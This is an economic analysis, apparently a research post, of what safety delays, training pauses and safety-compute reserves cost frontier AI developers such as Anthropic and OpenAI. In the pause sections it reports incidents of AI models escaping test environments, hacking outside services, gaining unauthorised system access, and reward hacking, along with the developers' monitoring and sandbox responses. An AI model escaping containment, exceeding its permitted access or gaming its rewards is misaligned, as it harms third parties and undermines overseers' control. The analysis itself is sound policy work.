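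A lead in quality matters more for some kinds of work than for others. Demirer and colleagues scored models on an index of test results and averaged the scores of the models people used for each kind of task. The average was highest for programming, at 0.51, and lowest for translation, at 0.32. Across all uses, 90% of tokens went to models scoring about 0.6 or less, although the best available scored above 0.7. Programmers and lawyers moved to new models quickly, while people using models for marketing or trivia often stayed with an older version. A developer that sells mainly to programmers, as Anthropic does, therefore has more to lose from a late release than one whose customers want translations.

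### Whether customers stay

Customers who use several models at once, which economists call multi-homing, should be easier to lose because they already have an alternative set up. Fradkin found that the coding apps Cline and Roo Code both sent work to a mix of models, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet used most and Gemini 2.5 Pro second. This doesn't show that individual users multi-home, since an app can have thousands of users who each favour one model.

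The company-level evidence points to more loyalty, but it reveals little about loyalty to a developer. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. Most of these firms still gave over 90% of their use to a single model, which the researchers interpret as experimentation. However, the dates match those of the Azure data, and OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Azure in that period, so many of the firms may have been choosing between two OpenAI models.

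OpenRouter published its own, larger study with Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that has invested in it. In *State of AI* (2025), Aubakirova and colleagues examined more than 100 trillion tokens and found that the people who stayed longest with a model were often early adopters. They argue that the model was the first to handle a task these users needed done, so the users built their work around it. In the most loyal groups, which included early users of Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, roughly 40% were still using the model after five months. This is the best evidence in the usage data for a first-mover advantage, although most users in even these groups had left by then, some presumably for the same developer's next model.

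Anthropic's customers have been spending more. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) puts the company's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning that its customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total, after subtracting the spending of those who left. Total revenue grew about thirteenfold over the same year. If the company measured both in the same way, about 70% of its revenue came from customers it already had a year before. Losing a customer early could therefore mean losing years of growth in that customer's spending. But these customers could also have multiplied their spending at OpenAI, which Anthropic's retention figure doesn't measure.

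Many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term commitment and could cut their spending at any time, according to Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*. Anthropic's tools may hold customers better than its contracts do. In the third quarter, more than half of the customers spending at least $100,000 a year used both its developer platform and one of its applications, up from about 30% at the end of 2025. PitchBook argues that Claude Code is embedded so deeply in the systems companies use to test and release software that changing the model wouldn't dislodge it. But in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes described this kind of integration as something Anthropic still has to achieve. PitchBook also writes for investors, who want to hear about lasting advantages.

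### Whether they leave for a lower price

Matt Rogers, who runs the technology company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential" (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). Demirer and colleagues found that open models, which other companies can host, cost almost 90% less than closed models with similar test scores. Yet open models handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025.

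In 2026, open models' share of usage grew much more than their share of revenue. Vercel, a company that hosts software, runs a gateway like OpenRouter's. Yeni Şafak reports that over half of the text passing through it went to open models by August, up from 13% in April, but that Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. In July, Anthropic had 65.1% of the spending and 30% of the tokens, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* (2026). Those shares imply that Anthropic charged more than four times as much per token as the other developers combined.

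This fits the economic model in *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics. When a cheap open model appears, users who get little value from AI switch to it, while those who get a lot stay with the premium product. The premium developer then cuts prices for the users in between. Anthropic did cut the price of Claude Opus, which sits below its most expensive models, by 20% in September. Dollars measure the cost of a delay better than tokens do, since a developer can lose a lot of low-priced traffic without losing much profit.

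Demirer and colleagues also estimated how strongly use responds to price by comparing companies that host the same model. When a company cut its price by 1%, use of the model through that company rose by slightly more than 1%. That's a weak response for an identical product, which suggests that many users don't shop around from day to day. The researchers couldn't fully separate the effect of prices on demand from the effect of demand on prices, and the estimate doesn't cover switches from one model to another.

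### Customers the marketplaces miss

Marketplaces account for only a small part of the trade. OpenRouter's users were spending a little over $200,000 a day in April 2025, or about $73 million a year. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that businesses were spending $3.5 billion a year on this kind of access at the start of 2025 and $8.4 billion by mid-year. OpenRouter therefore had about 1–2% of the market.

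OpenRouter's data leave out consumer subscriptions, such as ChatGPT's, and companies that buy directly from a developer. Anthropic's five largest customers, who account for about a quarter of its revenue, could leave without changing OpenRouter's figures. Fradkin notes that Cursor, a popular coding tool, doesn't appear to use OpenRouter either. Ramp's records of business spending also cover direct purchases, but only by companies that use Ramp.

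Marketplaces like OpenRouter probably attract the customers who find it easiest to switch models, because they sell easy switching. A typical business is likely to switch more slowly. This makes it more striking that OpenRouter users showed so little sign of abandoning Claude when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same data provide almost no guidance about consumers.

### Anthropic's slow quarter

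Anthropic's slowdown in the third quarter of 2026 is the obvious evidence that losing a lead is expensive. Asianet Newsable reports that revenue grew by 47%, after more than doubling in each of the previous two quarters. thezvi blames weaker models, writing that people disliked Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive.

The timing fits only part of that account. Anthropic's run rate rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, or about 18% a month, according to figures that the Financial Times obtained and Willison relays. At the July rate, the company earned about $5.4 billion that month, which leaves an average of $5.8 billion a month for August and September, so growth fell to roughly 4% a month. OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September, too late to have caused a slowdown that probably began in August. A likelier cause is GPT-5.6, which OpenAI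 launched in July along with a large price cut. Summer holidays would also fit the dates.

The shortfall estimated from the accounts was between $1.5 billion and $11 billion, depending on what counts as a normal quarter. The larger figure assumes another quarter of 144% growth. Anthropic couldn't have sustained that rate for long, because its revenue would have passed $160 billion a quarter by early 2027.

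Factors other than model quality can explain much of the smaller shortfall. The price cuts and discounts that Anthropic disclosed account for about $600 million. Distillation, at 5–7% of revenue, would have brought in $580 million to $810 million in the second quarter, so cutting back on it could have cost up to that much. Together, these account for up to $1.4 billion. Business Standard also reports secondhand that Meta and Microsoft, both large customers, were using more of their own AI tools. Some of the price cuts may have been a response to weaker models, and Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much distillation revenue it gave up. Still, the quarter provides no firm evidence that several months of weaker models cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

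Anthropic seems to have expected a quick recovery. A person who attended its investor presentation told Reuters that the company forecast a run rate of $110 billion by the end of the year. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated the run rate at about $74 billion after the third quarter, so the forecast implied growth of nearly 50% in three months. A company about to sell shares has an incentive to be optimistic, but if Anthropic meets the forecast, few customers can have left permanently.

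Shetti and Basil, in *La croissance du chiffre d'affaires d'Anthropic ralentit*, report that some investors lowered their valuation of the company from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion after it presented its finances. That $500 billion fall is far larger than any estimate of the missing revenue. Besides the slowdown, investors cited volatile markets, too many bets on AI and political opposition to data centres, so only part of the fall could be due to a lost lead.

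### The strongest model and the cheaper ones

Spending on Claude Fable 5 seems to be evidence against this. Although Fable was stronger than Anthropic's Opus models, it received only 8% of the July spending that Ramp tracked, less than a third of what the cheaper Opus 4.8 received. The ten models on Ramp's list account for 63% of the tracked spending, and Fable's share of those ten is about 13%. If customers don't want the best model, delaying it should cost little.

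Fable had other handicaps besides its price. Anthropic released it in June with a policy of keeping users' prompts and the model's responses for 30 days to check for misuse. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that business customers disliked the policy and that Anthropic listed it as a business risk because rivals might offer to keep no data. OpenAI announced such an offer in August. In November, Anthropic began to let businesses store the data on their own servers instead. The model had also been off the market for a time before returning in July, which probably also hurt it.

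Fable's weak sales are therefore partly a cost of safety measures, and they don't show how the model would have sold without those measures. The damage to Anthropic as a whole looks smaller, because customers who objected to the policy could buy one of its Opus models instead. On Vercel's gateway, Anthropic's share of spending stayed above 60% every month from December 2025 to July 2026, despite the interruption to Fable.

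Opus 5 had a faster start. Anthropic released it on 24 July, and it took 3.5% of the month's spending in eight days. At that pace, it would have taken about 14% in a full month. Delaying a model like Opus would probably have cost more than delaying Fable for the same time, even though Fable was stronger.

Most customers may compare models at a price they are willing to pay, which would explain both the slow start to Anthropic's autumn and the weak demand for Fable. These customers may care a lot whether Opus or GPT-5.6 is better, but very little about the most powerful model on sale. Habit must matter too, because Opus 4.8 led Ramp's list in the same month that, according to thezvi, people disliked it.

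### Which lead a short delay puts at risk

A developer can lead by offering something first, by having a better model, or by having more customers. A safety delay reduces these leads at very different speeds.

Each day of delay shortens the developer's lead in time by a day. The lead in quality disappears only if a rival launches a better model during the delay, which would leave the developer launching the second-best model. If models stay at the top for a median of about seven weeks and the chance of being overtaken is constant, this would happen in about 13% of ten-day delays and 35% of 30-day delays. The lead in customers shrinks only if the rival's model also persuades people to switch, and the cost depends on how long they stay away.

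Suppose that a share σ of revenue moves to a rival because of the delay and stays there for T days after the release. If those customers are as profitable as the rest, the developer loses σ × T days' worth of its gross profit:

L = σ × T × (gross profit per day)

The forgone revenue F can also be measured in days of gross profit. In the middle estimate for a 30-day delay, a fifth of gross profit depends on the new model, and the developer loses the equivalent of 27 days of that fifth, or 5.4 days of its whole gross profit. L is larger than F when σ × T exceeds 5.4.

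| How long the spending stays away | Share of revenue that must leave for L to equal F |
|---|---|
| 90 days | 6% |
| One year | 1.5% |
| Two years | 0.7% |
| One year in which it would have grown ninefold | 0.4% |

The last row assumes that lost customers would have increased their spending as Anthropic's customers did over the past year. Such increases are unlikely to continue now that growth has slowed. Marketplace users belong nearer the first row, because they change models every few months. Companies that have built their software around one developer's tools are less likely to leave, but those that do may stay away for years. If one of Anthropic's five largest customers, which average 5% of revenue each, left for about 110 days, L would equal F.

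An established developer with older models to sell would probably not lose customers worth 6% of its revenue because of a 30-day delay. Users can keep working with the current model, and the usage data show little sign that they leave as soon as a rival launches a better one. The estimate of F is therefore a reasonable first approximation of the whole cost, unless a major customer is choosing a supplier that month.

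Delay is riskier in a new market, because everyone is choosing for the first time and the late developer has no other product to offer them. Anthropic was in that position when it held Claude back in 2022. Amodei thinks the company probably gave up the lead among consumers, but in April 2026 it passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to Ramp data cited by Axios.

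## Capital costs: what a paused training run costs

The estimates so far cover delays in releasing a finished model. Some commitments apply earlier, during training. Pausing a training run loses no sales that day, but the developer keeps paying for the chips.

### Bills that continue during a pause

A developer that rents its chips still owes rent during a pause. One that owns its chips still bears depreciation, because they lose value as they age and better chips appear, even when idle. It also pays interest on any money it borrowed to buy them. Anthropic's junior debt seemed to trade at around 8.5%, according to thezvi, and at that rate each billion dollars of borrowing costs about $3.3 million a fortnight. Idle chips use less electricity, which saves money if the developer is billed for usage, but contracts that reserve power and space usually charge for the reserved capacity. The developer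 also keeps paying its staff, and Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026.

A cloud provider's price already covers its depreciation, interest and power, so an estimate that starts from rent shouldn't add them again. If the developer leases chips and pays someone else to house them, as Anthropic increasingly does according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, hosting is a separate charge.

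*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) describes the terms of Anthropic's main computing contracts, as disclosed in its S-1.

| Supplier | Commitment | Term | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google-designed chips) | About $161.2bn | Five-year leases | Only on default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5bn | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |
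| Google | At least $114.5bn | To July 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach and fails to remedy it |
| Amazon | At least $110bn | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits such a breach |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | To May 2033 | Such a breach by Microsoft, or capacity it fails to deliver |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6bn | Into 2033 | Such a breach by Nscale, or missed delivery or availability targets |
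| Lambda | About $41.3bn | Into 2034 | Such a breach by Lambda, missed delivery milestones, or (for most of the sum) failure to secure a site in time |

None of these terms lets Anthropic stop paying when it pauses a training run. Reuters found that Anthropic either couldn't cancel about 80% of the spending planned in an earlier draft of the prospectus or would owe it regardless of use (carried by CNA as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*). By 2 November the commitments had grown to $895.4 billion, with $70 billion due in the next 12 months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*.

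Anthropic may be able to pause for two weeks without owing extra under its take-or-pay contracts. According to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*, Anthropic must pay the difference if its spending through April 2036 falls below the minimum. If the minimum applies only to the whole term, Anthropic could use less during a pause and make up for it later. SpaceXAI charges a monthly fee, so a two-week pause would save nothing on its contracts, although they are the easiest to leave.

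### The formula

During a pause, the developer loses the work the chips would have done, which belongs in W (displaced work). The developer owes the rent on the chips either way, so the rent is not a cost of the pause. Rent is still a way to estimate what the lost work was worth, because a company wouldn't normally rent chips for work it expected to be worth less than the rent.

For a pause of d days:

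Cost = d × K × u × (1 − s) + R + G

- K is the cost of the developer's computing capacity per day.
- u is the share of that capacity that the pause takes away from its original work.
- s is the value of whatever those chips do instead, as a fraction of the value of the original work. It is zero if they stand idle.
- R is the cost of restarting.
- G is the loss from the delay to the next model.

The term s accounts for the savings from moving chips to other work during a pause. Anthropic says it runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and that customers want more than it can supply, so chips released from training could serve customers. They could also run smaller experiments or safety tests. Normally s can't exceed 1, because if the other work were worth more than the training run, the developer would already be doing it.

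The reason for the pause affects s. If the developer is alarmed by one model, it can move other work onto that model's chips almost immediately. If the developer no longer trusts the computing environment, it also has to stop many of its other experiments.

Developers save copies of a partly trained model as they go, so they can restart a run without repeating work. Most of R is the engineering needed before the restart, such as moving jobs to more secure systems and checking the tasks the model trains on.

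G, the cost of a late release, overlaps with the cost of the idle chips. A developer can rent extra chips to catch up, in which case it may still release the next model on time, or it can spend nothing extra and release late. Adding the full value of the idle chips to the full cost of a late release would therefore count much of the same loss twice. G should include only the cost of the delay that remains after the developer has caught up as far as it can.

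### Two weeks at a disclosed price

The SpaceXAI contracts provide a recent price for a very large block of capacity. According to the S-1, as quoted by Hindustan Times, the fees will be about $3.1 billion a month, or about $102 million a day, once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. At that price, a two-week pause would cost about $1.4 billion if all the capacity stood idle, and about $0.3 billion if the developer put four-fifths of it to equally good use.

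The table gives the first term of the formula for other combinations. It leaves out restart costs and the delay to the next model.

| Share of capacity affected | Chips stand idle | Other work worth half as much | Other work worth 80% as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $1.4bn | $710m | $290m |
| Half | $710m | $360m | $140m |
| A fifth | $290m | $140m | $57m |

These figures are illustrations based on a disclosed price, not any developer's actual loss. Anthropic didn't yet have the full capacity when it paused some of its training in the summer, and it uses the capacity for more than training. When the first SpaceX deal was announced in May, Anthropic said it would use the chips to serve subscribers, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*.

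Anthropic's own spending is of a similar size. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reports that its computing and infrastructure expenses rose to about $10 billion in the third quarter. That averages $1.5 billion a fortnight, including the chips that served customers, which would keep running during a training pause. At least two-thirds of Anthropic's computing in the first half of the year went on research, training and internal use. If that share held in the third quarter, stopping all of that work for a fortnight would have idled about $1 billion of capacity. The amount is rising quickly, since the $70 billion due over the next 12 months averages $2.7 billion a fortnight.

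A two-week delay to Anthropic's next model would cost the company less than that, between $220 million and $420 million on the assumptions used earlier for a month's delay (a fifth of gross profit depends on the newest model, its premium halves every three months, and rivals don't wait). The rent figure is higher because developers spend more on research than the next model alone seems likely to earn, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. They presumably expect the work to pay off in later models too. If they are wrong, rent overstates the cost of a pause.

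### Rent and the cost of owning chips

The original SpaceX deal cost at most $7.80 per GPU per hour. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), gives a fee of $1.25 billion a month. HotHardware reports that the deal included more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs (the processors used to train many AI models), drawing over 300 megawatts at a site called Colossus 1. Dividing the fee by the number of GPUs gives the $7.80 figure, but the true rate was lower because the fee also covered newer chips at a second site, Colossus II.

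SpaceX's costs as the owner look much smaller. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that SpaceX built the first two clusters at Colossus II for $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark, which puts the benchmark at about $11 million per megawatt, or $11 billion per gigawatt. Morningstar concludes that SpaceX could recover its infrastructure spending in under a month. But the $2.7 million figure almost certainly covers only buildings and power equipment, because at Colossus 1's chip density it comes to less than $4,000 per GPU, and GPUs of this kind sell for tens of thousands of dollars.

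The full cost of ownership includes the chips. For a rough estimate, suppose each GPU costs $40,000, including its share of the servers and networking, and lasts five years. Suppose also the building costs as much as the industry benchmark and lasts 15 years, and the owner borrows all the money at 8.5%. Colossus 1 would then cost about $8 million a day before electricity and staff, or $1.60 per GPU per hour. Even if Colossus II doubled the number of chips in the deal, the rent would be nearly $3.90 per GPU per hour, more than twice the cost of ownership.

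On these assumptions, a developer that owned its chips would record less than half as much expense for an idle fortnight as one that rented them. But the owner could lose as much as the renter if it could have rented the chips out. SpaceX already trains its Grok models on some of its hardware and rents the rest to Anthropic. Depreciation can therefore understate the cost of a pause when other companies want the chips.

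### When compute is scarce

Even rent can understate the cost of a pause. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, so its rent reflects what chips were worth when it signed. In the third quarter of 2026, customers wanted more capacity than it had booked, and it spent $5 billion on more expensive capacity at short notice. A developer in that position can't replace two weeks of lost capacity at the contract price.

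Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic earned $2.08 of revenue for every dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter. If each dollar of idle capacity loses that much revenue, the fortnight in the example costs $3.0 billion with everything idle and $0.6 billion with four-fifths in good use. This multiplier is crude because it is an average over all of Anthropic's computing, and the last chips added probably earn less than the average. Some of the revenue also goes to the cloud companies that resell Claude.

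Scarcity also makes chips less likely to sit idle during a pause. If Anthropic had paused a large training run in the third quarter, it could have used those chips to serve customers and bought less of the expensive short-term capacity.

If demand falls short, the rent will overstate the cost of a pause. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will average $103 billion a year once fully delivered, about one and a half times its annualized third-quarter revenue. If revenue doesn't catch up, Anthropic will barely use some of that capacity even without a safety commitment, so pausing a training run would cost much less than the rent.

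### OpenAI's pauses

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided job by job what else could resume.

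OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it gets, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It disclosed the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) but did not say what day it began. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued.

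Another restriction began on 7 August, when OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had "critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, many Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. The company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

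The "two-week pause" was therefore one of several overlapping stops, and some work was on hold for more than two weeks. A cost estimate that covers only those two weeks would omit the delay to the largest run, but including the company's whole research capacity for that period would count a lot of work that never stopped.

OpenAI wrote in August that meeting the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no dollar figure then or in its September post, and press reports of its account in October don't contain one. The statement also covers all the security work, including the engineering, so a figure for it would not have isolated the cost of the pause.

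The second halt was shorter but broader. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to its 23 October account, which is quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* gives 20 September, which fits the company's count of 11 days.

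Some of the substitute work in September was clearly useful. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and they found software flaws that the company then fixed, including one in a widely used compression tool (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). But OpenAI's researchers could not use its best models for their own work during this pause, so each day of it may have cost more than a day of the August pause.

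OpenAI's September measures may keep costing it money long after its chips are back in use. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, so they practise browsing on stored copies of web pages. They may learn less that way, and the formula for a pause doesn't include that loss.

### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published on 31 August, the company then paused outside organisations' cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. Both had resumed by the time of the post.

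For several weeks, Anthropic also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. It told Axios that it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the sandboxes that isolate the models (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring. Anthropic didn't publish a cost.

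Pausing particular training environments doesn't necessarily idle any chips, because the model can train on other tasks in the meantime. The loss would then be what the model failed to learn, and s might be close to 1. This makes Anthropic's summer pause look cheaper than OpenAI's, although neither company has said how much computing power its pause affected.

In February, Anthropic had also discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after it noticed the model finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks. In this case Anthropic had already done the computing and had to repeat it from a saved copy. If the run had used a fifth of the capacity in the SpaceXAI example, those three days would have cost about $60 million in computing.

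In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments and put them back only after fixing them. The freeze applied to changes, so it probably used more staff time than chip time.

A separate security effort that began in early April moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Axios mentions this effort alongside the summer pauses, but most of the teams had finished by early summer, before the July disclosure. Counting it as a response to the July incidents would overstate the cost of the summer pauses.

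The engineers' wages were small compared with the cost of computing. Assuming each engineer cost $1 million a year, the whole group would have cost about $6 million a fortnight. The features they didn't build may have been worth more, but Anthropic's accounts don't give the value of unfinished features.

### From a pause to a commitment

OpenAI's research and development spending provides a basis for a rough guess at the cost of its two-week pause. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $15 billion on research and development in 2025, including staff, or about $575 million every two weeks. If spending had doubled by August 2026, two weeks would have cost $1.15 billion. At that rate, the loss would be about $140 million if the pause affected a quarter of the work and the substitute work was worth half as much, or about $575 million if it affected half the work and there was no useful substitute.

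The doubling, the shares and the value of the substitute work are all assumptions. Only OpenAI can replace them with real figures, and it would need to disclose both how it used its chips during the pause and what it pays for them. Neither result includes the longer hold on the largest training run, restart costs or any delay to later models.

Not all of the loss is a cost of keeping a safety commitment. OpenAI's models had broken into other companies' systems, and OpenAI would have had to repair its research environment even if it had never made a commitment. A company that cared only about profit would also want to avoid another break-in. The cost of the commitment includes only the losses from stopping more work, or stopping it for longer, than OpenAI would have without the commitment.

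The hold on Astra is more clearly tied to a specific promise. Axios reports that OpenAI's preparedness framework required the company to slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. But the same security work also responded to the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI said its new approach went beyond the framework. Some of the delay therefore came from a written commitment, some from ordinary repair work and some from extra caution that the commitment didn't require.

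## Compute disclosures: what safety research and monitoring displace

A training pause takes chips away from their usual work for a few weeks, while other commitments take a smaller share of a developer's compute for years. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured to a new safety team, and it now runs monitoring software alongside its riskiest training. Developers rarely publish how much compute such work uses. When they do, an outsider can estimate what it costs, although the estimate depends heavily on how much the chips would have earned doing other work.

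### From a share to a price

Suppose that a developer pays K dollars a year for compute and that safety work uses a share q of it. The displaced work is then worth

W = q × K × (v / r)

Here r is the rent for one chip for an hour, and v is the shadow price of that hour, meaning what the developer would have gained from its best alternative use. That use might be running a research team's next experiment or serving a paying customer who is waiting for capacity.

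A developer that can rent as many chips as it likes will keep renting until another hour brings in no more than it costs. The shadow price then equals the rent, and W is q × K. The two prices differ when the developer can't adjust the amount it rents so freely.

Replacing the chips that safety work occupies can cost a developer more than it now pays for them. One reason is an old contract that still charges last year's rent. The price of GPU time has risen by about 30% in 2026, probably in part because of demand from frontier developers, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

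Scarcity can widen the gap. In May 2026, researchers at the same institute estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply (listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*). As long as someone is selling capacity at short notice, the shadow price can't exceed the price of that capacity, because the developer can buy replacements. Anthropic bought capacity this way in the third quarter. If there is nothing to buy, that limit disappears, and the developer has to turn away customers to give chips to safety work.

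| Situation | What $1 of rented compute is worth to the developer |
|---|---|
| It can rent more at the price it already pays | $1 |
| Rents have risen 30% since it signed | $1.30 |
| No capacity for sale; the chips would earn Anthropic's average revenue across all its compute | $2.08 |
| No capacity for sale; the chips would earn the average revenue of those serving customers | About $6 |
| It has booked more than it can use | Less than $1, perhaps close to nothing |

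The $2.08 is the second-quarter average used earlier to price a training pause. The $6 figure is that average divided by the share of Anthropic's compute that served customers, about a third. Both figures somewhat overstate the loss because they are averages.

### Which work gives way

OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments, according to an estimate Epoch AI published in October 2025. Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $7 billion on compute that year, about $5 billion of it on research and development and about $2 billion on inference. Only a minority of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, failed runs and unreleased models.

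Inference may have taken a larger share in 2025. Epoch AI cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute that year. Epoch's estimate of the company's margins implies that about $8.8 billion of that went on running its models, which would leave roughly $7 billion, or 45%, for research and training. The $16 billion and $8.8 billion figures come from different reports and may not cover exactly the same chips.

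This split affects the cost because a planned final training run is hard to shrink, while experiments are easy to drop one at a time. A research director who loses a few percent of the chips will cancel the least promising experiments first. The loss per chip therefore starts small and rises as the reserve grows, so a 20% reserve should cost more than four times as much as a 5% one.

A formula for research progress gives a sense of scale. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

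(labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Moving 6% of R&D compute to safety work multiplies progress by 0.94^0.45, or about 0.97. After a year, the developer's software would be about ten days behind where it would otherwise have been. Moving 20% would put it about 35 days behind. If the same share of researchers moved too, the lags would grow to about 22 and 73 days.

Tadepalli argues that growth in research compute explains more of Anthropic's recent acceleration than METR allowed. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI itself, while Tadepalli attributes less than half. If he is right, a chip taken from research costs Anthropic more than METR's figures suggest. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides some evidence on the other side. Barnett catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, estimated the compute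 behind each, and concluded that compute limits alone would be unlikely to slow such innovation dramatically. But he also found that the compute needed for the more demanding innovations doubles every year, so a fixed percentage of compute committed to safety may displace more valuable work over time.

Neither analysis covers everything a reserve could displace. Greenblatt's formula describes better software, so it leaves out the fact that a developer loses some capability when it trains its final model on fewer chips with the same software.

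### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic has published the best available measurement of this kind. In September 2026, it proposed that developers report how much of their research is done by AI, how well they oversee their AI agents and how they allocate compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of the company's own figures. Anthropic warns that these would probably change if developers coordinated to slow down.

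During one week, 13–20 July, about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the company considers this figure conservative because it counted as capability work any compute that advanced safety and capability equally. An experiment that made Claude more reliable and safer in equal measure would therefore not count toward the 6%.

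Press accounts disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Soni took it to be the share of compute for AI-conducted research that went to safety. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* give the same reading, and *אנתרופיק מציגה*, in the Israeli newspaper Globes, states it most clearly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead presents 12% as the share of all R&D compute that went to AI-driven research.

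The first reading is much more likely. It also fits *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, in which Ghaffary wrote that safety's share was between 6% and 12%, depending on the type of research. She applied that range to all of Anthropic's computing resources and described the work as safety monitoring, whereas the other accounts refer to R&D compute and to safety work in general. At least a sixth and perhaps a third of Anthropic's compute lies outside R&D, so the two compute bases differ substantially.

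If AI-driven research is part of the total and 12% of its compute went to safety, it can't have used more than half of all R&D compute, or safety's overall share would have exceeded 6%. The 12% therefore shouldn't be added to the 6%, and it doesn't set an upper limit on Anthropic's safety compute.

### What the 6% is worth

Anthropic's S-1 doesn't disclose what the company spends on safety, so the dollar value has to come from its total compute costs. The table assumes that

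- two-thirds of those costs went on R&D, the minimum share that Anthropic reported for research, training and internal use in the first half of 2026;
- safety work used the same mix of chips as other research;
- the week in July was typical of the whole year.

| Total spending on compute | 6% of R&D compute, per week | Per year, at the rent paid | Per year, if replacements cost 30% more | Per year, if each dollar would have earned $2.08 |
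|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-quarter rate ($5.6bn a quarter) | $17m | $0.9bn | $1.2bn | $1.9bn |
| Third-quarter rate ($10bn a quarter) | $31m | $1.6bn | $2.1bn | $3.3bn |
| Payments due over the next 12 months ($70bn) | $54m | $2.8bn | $3.6bn | $5.8bn |

The sample week fell early in the third quarter, so it probably falls between the first two rows. At the rent paid, that range is $0.9 billion to $1.6 billion a year. The last column is a poor guide to the ordinary case because Anthropic could still buy capacity.

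The weakest assumption is that the week was typical. A single large training run can use a lot of R&D compute for a month and then end, which would change safety's percentage without any change in safety work. Anthropic's summer pauses may also have affected the mix. Anthropic says it will publish the measurements regularly, and a few more weeks of data would show whether 6% is normal. The two-thirds share could be too low, because it is a minimum, or too high, because "internal use" may include staff using Claude for work unrelated to AI research.

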